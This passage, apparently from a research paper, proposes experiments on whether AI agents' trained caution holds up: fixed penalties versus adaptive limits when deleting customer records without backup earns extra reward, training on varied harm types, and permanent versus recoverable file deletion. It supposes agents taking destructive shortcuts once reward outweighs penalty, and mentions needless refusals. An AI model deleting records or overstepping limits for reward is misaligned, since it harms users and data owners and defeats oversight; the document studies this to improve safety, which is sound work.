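Controlled experiments could distinguish between these explanations. The two-path example predicts that caution learned from a fixed penalty will fail during further training once a new task's extra reward for a harmful shortcut exceeds the penalty. Researchers could test this in simulated office software where the fastest way to finish is to delete customer records without a backup. One copy of an agent would lose 1.5 points for each such deletion. Another would have a separate limit on these deletions, set close to zero, with a multiplier that adjusts during training. Both would keep their penalty or limit while they trained on new tasks in which the shortcut was worth 1, 1.4, 1.6 or 2 extra points.

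The copy with the fixed penalty should start to delete records when the extra reward rises from 1.4 to 1.6 points, while the copy with the limit should stay near that limit throughout. If the fixed penalty still prevents deletions when the extra reward is 2 points, even after long training, the agent has probably learned a more general aversion to the shortcut than the penalty's size explains.

Results from Kim and colleagues' maze and Lindner and colleagues' driving data suggest that variety in the source data matters more than quantity. If the same is true for agents, training on several kinds of harm should protect better against a new kind than training on the same number of examples of one kind. An experiment could test this with private data leaks, unauthorised payments, destroyed records and weakened security settings. Researchers would hold out one kind, train one group of agents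 on 3,000 examples of a single remaining kind, and train another on 1,000 examples of each of the three remaining kinds. They would then test both groups on the held-out kind, and repeat the experiment with each kind held out in turn.

Researchers would have to check that the kinds of harm used in training and testing did not overlap, because SafeVLA's original labels already covered nearly all of its supposedly new violations. They should run the same tests on the model before safety training, to measure how much of its caution came from pretraining. Giving some agents a one-sentence rule about the held-out harm would show how far a stated rule can replace training. Researchers would also need to count completed tasks and needless refusals.

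A change in dynamics will probably cause problems even when the rule stays the same, as it did for a robot that had learned its braking distance on a dry floor. An agent trained where deleted files go to a recycle bin will probably be too quick to delete them where deletion is permanent. Researchers could test this by building two file systems that have identical tools and differ only in whether deletion is permanent, then training agents in the one with the recycle bin and testing them in both. In one version of the test, the agent could read in the tool's description that deletion is permanent, while in another it could find this out only by opening a settings page.

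If agents are careful only when the description warns them, the description gave them the missing information, but training has not taught them to look for it. Agents that check the settings page before deleting anything important would have learned to prevent the loss itself. If agents delete files as freely with the warning as without it, a shared language has not solved the problem the robot had with the wet floor.
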